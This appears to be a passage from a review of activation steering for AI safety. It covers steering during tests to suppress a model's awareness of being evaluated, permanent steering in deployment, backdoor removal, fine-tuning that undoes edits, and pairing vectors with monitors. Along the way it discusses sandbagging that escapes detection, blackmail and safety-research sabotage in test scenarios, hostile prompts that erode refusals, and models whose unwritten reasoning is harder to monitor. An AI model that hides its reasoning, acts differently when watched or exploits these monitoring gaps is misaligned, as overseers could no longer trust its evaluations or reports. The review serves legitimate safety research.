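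Even complete suppression of test awareness may miss the part of the network that controls behavior. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* examined a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that distinguished test framing from deployment framing, with a score of about 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. As the title indicates, the direction did not detect deliberate underperformance. If a vector represents the model's recognition of a test but another part of the model determines its response, subtracting the vector could lower every measure of awareness without changing behavior.

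A convincing null result would therefore need a positive control, a case where the correct outcome is known. As Hua and colleagues did, the evaluators could train a copy of the model to show some harmless behaviour only when it believes it is deployed. They could then apply the same vector at the same layers and strength, in scenarios as elaborate as the real ones. If steering failed to bring out the planted behaviour, an unchanged rate of blackmail would be uninformative. If it succeeded, the edit could at least change behaviour that depends on test awareness, although a planted behaviour may be easier to change than one the model acquired in ordinary training.

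Evaluators who use steering to reduce a model's awareness of being tested would also have to show that this awareness fell to its level in real deployment, both in the model's text and in its internal activity. The tool that measures internal awareness shouldn't be built from the same contrasting examples as the steering vector, and its false-positive rate should be measured on real deployment transcripts. It should also detect suspicion caused by the steering itself, since a model trained to notice edits, like those in the work on steering awareness, might suspect a test because it was steered.

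The steered model must also still be capable of the misconduct. The team that worked on GLM-5 tested mathematics and tool use to check that steering had not caused serious damage. For blackmail, a closer test would be to have the steered model carry out a harmless plan of the same length. If it loses track halfway through, the absence of blackmail is not evidence that the model is safe.

The result should hold for several evaluation vectors, at a range of strengths and in each scenario separately, with many vectors from unrelated contrasts for comparison. If the unrelated vectors never produce misconduct either, the good conduct is robust to disturbance in general, which is stronger evidence than a null result from one carefully chosen vector.

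Tests on unedited models can provide a check that doesn't depend on steering. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions that prompt a model to reflect on its situation eliminated this awareness, even in capable models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants to test whether they would sabotage safety research. They also examined how well the models could tell the scenarios from deployment. Suppose a model behaves well without steering in a scenario it can't distinguish from real work, and equally well with steering in a scenario it can distinguish. The two results support each other, because a failed edit could explain only the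 second.

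## Steering as a standing control on deployed models

Evaluators steer a model only during a test, but a developer could leave a steering vector on for every user, for example to make the model flatter people less or invent fewer facts. If an edit fails during a test, someone may still question the misleading result, but after deployment the failure reaches a user, on an input that no evaluator chose and often with nobody checking the output.

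### The case for a permanent vector

Supporters usually begin by arguing that steering needs little computation and data. A steering vector is a list of a few thousand numbers, and adding it to the residual stream takes almost no computation. Goyal and Daumé learned theirs from 256 examples. Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on new examples, needs far more computing power.

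A vector is also easy to reverse. Setting its strength to zero immediately restores the original model, and a developer can use a different strength for each product. The third argument is that steering acts directly on the model's internal state. The model reads prompt instructions alongside the user's text, so the user can contradict them. Users can't remove a vector through their input, although their input can change its effect.

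Some recent results are encouraging. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two of the methods improved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on factual questions drawn from Wikipedia by 50 per cent over the unsteered model. GPT-6 Astra improved a small Qwen model's mathematics with an edit that ZhiW identified as a form of steering. Astra built the steering vector from short synthetic texts with and without repetition, which worked substantially better than using Qwen's own answers. Developers may therefore not need a large record of real failures to build a useful vector.

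The method that needs the least preparation comes from the Anthropic Fellows Program. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered open-weight models with the output vectors of existing neurons, without training or labeled examples. An active neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions of them, and a readout of what their output vectors promote. Steering with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

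A single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron contributes rather than which inputs activate it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John, the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" each time. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

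In the unedited model, however, the neuron's activation controls whether its vector is added to the residual stream and how strongly. An experimenter who adds the vector at a constant strength loses that control and is again applying one direction to every input.

Choosing a component by its description is risky too. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a test on ten groups of similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature would change the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and its rankings were scored from 0 for perfect to 0.5 for guesswork. Claude scored 0.446 when given the passages that activated each feature and the words it promoted. Adding a list of the later features that each one feeds into improved the score only to 0.355. The groups were deliberately hard, and features are not neurons, but anyone choosing a component for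 a deployed control should test its effect directly.

### Prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives

Steering's low compute needs are a weaker argument for it if an instruction in the prompt also takes little compute and works better. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods, ranked prompting first and fine-tuning second, ahead of the steering vectors it covered. Its tasks don't closely resemble safety uses, though. The concepts came from descriptions of SAE latents, and Goyal and Daumé point out that the model had to work each concept into its answer even where the concept made no sense.

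Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, chose targets that people might want, covering personality, sentiment and language features, with eight targets at each of three levels of detail. In sentiment, for example, a broad target is to sound enthusiastic, a narrower one is to do so with celebratory emphasis, and the narrowest is to use the word "hooray". GPT-4.1 mini gave each answer three scores from 0 to 4, for meeting the target, following the user's request and fluency, and the researchers combined them using the harmonic mean. These are the sentiment results for Gemma 2 9B.

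| Method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.61 | 1.40 | 0.00 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 3.18 | 3.39 | 2.99 |
| Averaged steering vector | 2.92 | 2.68 | 0.08 |
| Trained steering vector | 3.21 | 2.53 | 1.64 |

Across all targets, the instruction scored 3.10, the trained vector 2.56 and the averaged vector 1.98. Nearly all of the gap comes from the narrower targets. On broad targets, the trained vector scored about the same as the plain instruction in all three models that Xu and colleagues tested, but adding three worked examples to the prompt put prompting ahead in two of them.

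This agrees with Bas and Novak's results for personality traits and public figures. The reason is probably similar, since an average preserves little of a requirement to use one word at one point in an answer. The comparison may be slightly unfair to steering, because the researchers chose each vector's strength using only five examples, but a better strength seems very unlikely to raise 0.08 to 2.99.

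So a vector might help with a broad aim such as honesty, but is poorly suited to a specific rule, such as sending users who describe certain symptoms to a doctor. The benchmark also has no hostile users, so it doesn't test supporters' claim that a vector is harder for users to override through argument than an instruction. A developer can use both, and the ranking isn't evidence against adding a vector to a good prompt.

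### Changes to other behaviours

A permanent vector acts on every conversation, including those that have nothing to do with its purpose. To measure the consequences, Siu and colleagues steered models towards one goal and tested them on 17 datasets in seven areas of safety and ability. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

entanglement = √(mean of (steered score − original score)²)

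taken over the datasets outside the area they meant to change. It counts improvements as well as harm, since either is an unintended change. It can also understate a serious problem in one place. If 15 of 16 datasets stay the same and the last changes by 20 points, the result is only 5.

Reasoning changed little, with entanglement below 2 per cent in every case. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation, changed more, as did moral and political judgements. A developer who checked a vector only on general ability tests would therefore have missed the larger side effects.

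The balance between benefit and side effects depended heavily on the goal. For each combination of five methods and three models, Siu and colleagues divided the gain on the target by the entanglement, their measure of side effects. The gain was larger than the entanglement in 13 of the 15 combinations when the goal was to reduce bias, but in only 2 when it was to reduce hallucination. The gains on bias were always below 20 per cent, perhaps because the models already did well on those tests. In Gemma 2 2B, four of the five methods made hallucination worse on average.

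The side effects also differed in direction between models. Steering against one type of hallucination, in which the model contradicts the text it has been given, moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Testing a procedure on one model is therefore a poor guide to what it will do to another.

One remedy is conditional steering, which applies the vector only when a detector finds that the input needs it, so most conversations should be unaffected. On one set of prompts with inconsistent information, a conditional edit reduced Gemma's hallucinations by 54.5 per cent. In Llama, however, conditional steering against the same type of hallucination had severe side effects, including more explicit bias and weaker refusals of harmful requests. The condition limits which inputs are edited, but it can't reduce the edit's side effects on those inputs.

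Fine-tuning also has side effects. Siu and colleagues cite studies in which training on data unrelated to safety made a model less safe, and others in which training on human feedback increased flattery. A reasonable evaluation would compare steering's side effects with those of fine-tuning, but Siu and colleagues' experiments don't include that comparison.

A real service would probably need several vectors at once, one for each unwanted behaviour. Hewitt purposely built two vectors that added up to an unrelated third task, but also cites earlier studies that had trouble steering towards several concepts together.

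### Hostile prompts and hidden triggers

People will also try to break a deployed model. The over-refusal study by Goyal and Daumé, partly covered in the section on foreseeing failures, shows that the usual checks reveal little about how well a steered model resists such attempts. Steering usually preserved general knowledge and fluency, and in 9 of the 20 combinations of model and steering method, it raised the safety score on plainly harmful requests.

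Under hostile prompts, safety fell in all 20 combinations, including the nine that had looked safer than before. The drops ranged from 0.05 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Goyal and Daumé also reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Two included a test of whether closely related behaviour survived the edit, and none included a test of whether it survived hostile prompts.

The study is weaker evidence about vectors meant to make a model safer, because its vectors were meant to make the model more willing to answer, and some loss of resistance is unsurprising in that case. The experiment doesn't test whether a vector that strengthens refusals still works when a user is trying to get around it, which is what a defender would most like to know.

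Backdoors give a more direct test of steering as a safeguard. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only when the input contains a secret trigger. Thousands of altered copies of open models circulate online, mostly uploaded by individuals, and users can't easily tell whether one contains a backdoor. A steering vector that switched backdoors off without anyone having to find the trigger would be very useful.

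In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested whether steering could switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a steering direction from six general questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work on detecting backdoored models. Steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions. No single steering edit switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

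A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for the vector. The failure shows that a direction can help detect a backdoored model without being the one the backdoor acts through, much as a direction for recognising tests failed to pick out deliberate underperformance in the previous section. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers, so a vector that seemed harmless on such a benchmark might still have made the model's written answers worse.

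### Edits that remain while the behaviour returns

Developers often train a model further after its release, and those who publish its weights expect others to do so. A vector that they add at run time isn't part of the weights, so someone else who runs the model can simply leave it out. One solution is to build the edit into the weights. Suppose a layer computes Wz and adds the result to the residual stream, where W is a weight matrix and z is the layer's internal activity. To strengthen a direction d of length 1 by a factor a, replace W with

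W + a d dᵀW

The layer then adds its usual output, plus a times the part of that output that lies along d. This adds no run-time overhead, but it can't introduce a missing signal because it only multiplies what is there.

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) used this method to make five models answer more briefly. They then trained the models further in two ordinary ways: supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that score well on a model of human preferences. The table gives the average length, in tokens, of answers to 300 prompts asking for a brief summary.

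| Model | Unedited | Edited | Edited, then supervised | Edited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the three Llama models were as brief as before or briefer, Qwen had lost most of the effect, and SOLAR had lost all of it. The results varied so much that the five-model average, with about three quarters of the effect remaining, describes none of the models. RLHF left the effect almost intact in all five models. The two kinds of training used different data, so the contrast doesn't show that one method is safer than the other.

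The researchers then measured how much of the change to the weights each round of training had reversed. If ‖dᵀW‖ is the strength with which the weights write along d, the share reversed is

ρ = (strength after training − strength after the edit) / (original strength − strength after the edit)

so 0 means that the edit is intact and 1 means that the original strength has returned. Across all their experiments, ρ averaged 0.004 and never exceeded 0.0079. The training had restored the old behaviour by some other route. Glass and colleagues suggest that a model may fall back on circuits it already has, but they have not identified the route.

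This failure is silent and develops over time. An inspection of the weights would show the edit almost unchanged, even though the model no longer behaves accordingly. Even slight training pressure against the edit can cause this. In the study's other test, which edited how often the models refused requests, supervised fine-tuning removed 69 per cent of the effect on average, although only about 0.1 per cent of the training examples opposed the edit. RLHF removed 2 per cent.

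Steering can survive further training. The vector Hua and colleagues built from an early version of their model still worked on the later one. But two of the five models above reverted, even though all five had the same kind of edit and the same training data, and nothing in the weights distinguished those two from the others. Glass and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training, and their results give little reason to rely on a weaker check.

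### Steering as one layer of defence

A middle position is to use steering where it helps without depending on it. The developer measures how often the vector fails, adds a separate monitor to catch the failures, and decides in advance what will happen when the monitor raises an alarm. If steering fails on a share p of inputs, and the monitor misses a share m of those failures, then

share of inputs on which both fail = p × m

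If steering fails on 5 per cent of inputs and a monitor misses a tenth of those failures, 0.5 per cent of all inputs end in a failure that reaches a user. The monitor's miss rate, m, refers to failures of the steered model, not to bad answers in general. A monitor built from the same examples as the steering vector may have trouble with the same inputs. If it misses 60 per cent of the vector's failures, 3 per cent of all inputs end in a failure that reaches a user, and the monitor adds much less protection than its own test results would suggest.

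Measuring m takes many trials because only the trials that end in failure count towards it. At a failure rate of 5 per cent, a thousand trials produce about 50 failures. Even if the monitor catches all 50, it could still miss up to about 6 per cent of failures, according to the bound used in the section on foreseeing failures.

A model's self-reports can't replace a monitor. Kocielnik and colleagues found that largely separate directions control what a model reports about risk and what it does, so a steered model could describe itself as cautious and keep gambling.

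The fallback must not rely on the vector either. Reversibility, one of the supporters' main arguments, helps less than it seems to, because switching off a safety vector restores the behaviour it was added to correct. Switching it off is useful if the vector is causing damage, but if the vector has stopped working, the system needs to do something else, such as withhold the answer, pass the request to a different model, or ask a person to review it. Human review is practical only if false alarms are rare. On a service that gives a million answers a day, a monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of them creates 10,000 cases for people to read.

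Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic runs production monitors based on translating a model's internal activity into text, but its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These monitors only read activations, so a mistaken reading doesn't change the model's answer. A steering vector changes the computation behind every answer it is applied to, so the standard for relying on it should be at least as high.

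The same update also contains the best argument for continuing to work on internal controls. Developers have relied heavily on reading what a model writes, including its reasoning, but that text is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, the supporters' point about direct access to internal states becomes more important.

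The monitors that would back up a steering vector are also unproven. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wants monitoring that can trigger automated safeguards or human review when an AI agent makes a mistake or exceeds its instructions. But according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), many of the techniques are new, their limits are poorly understood, and some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops. A developer who combines steering with monitoring therefore has to test them together, and again whenever the model, the vector or the monitor changes.
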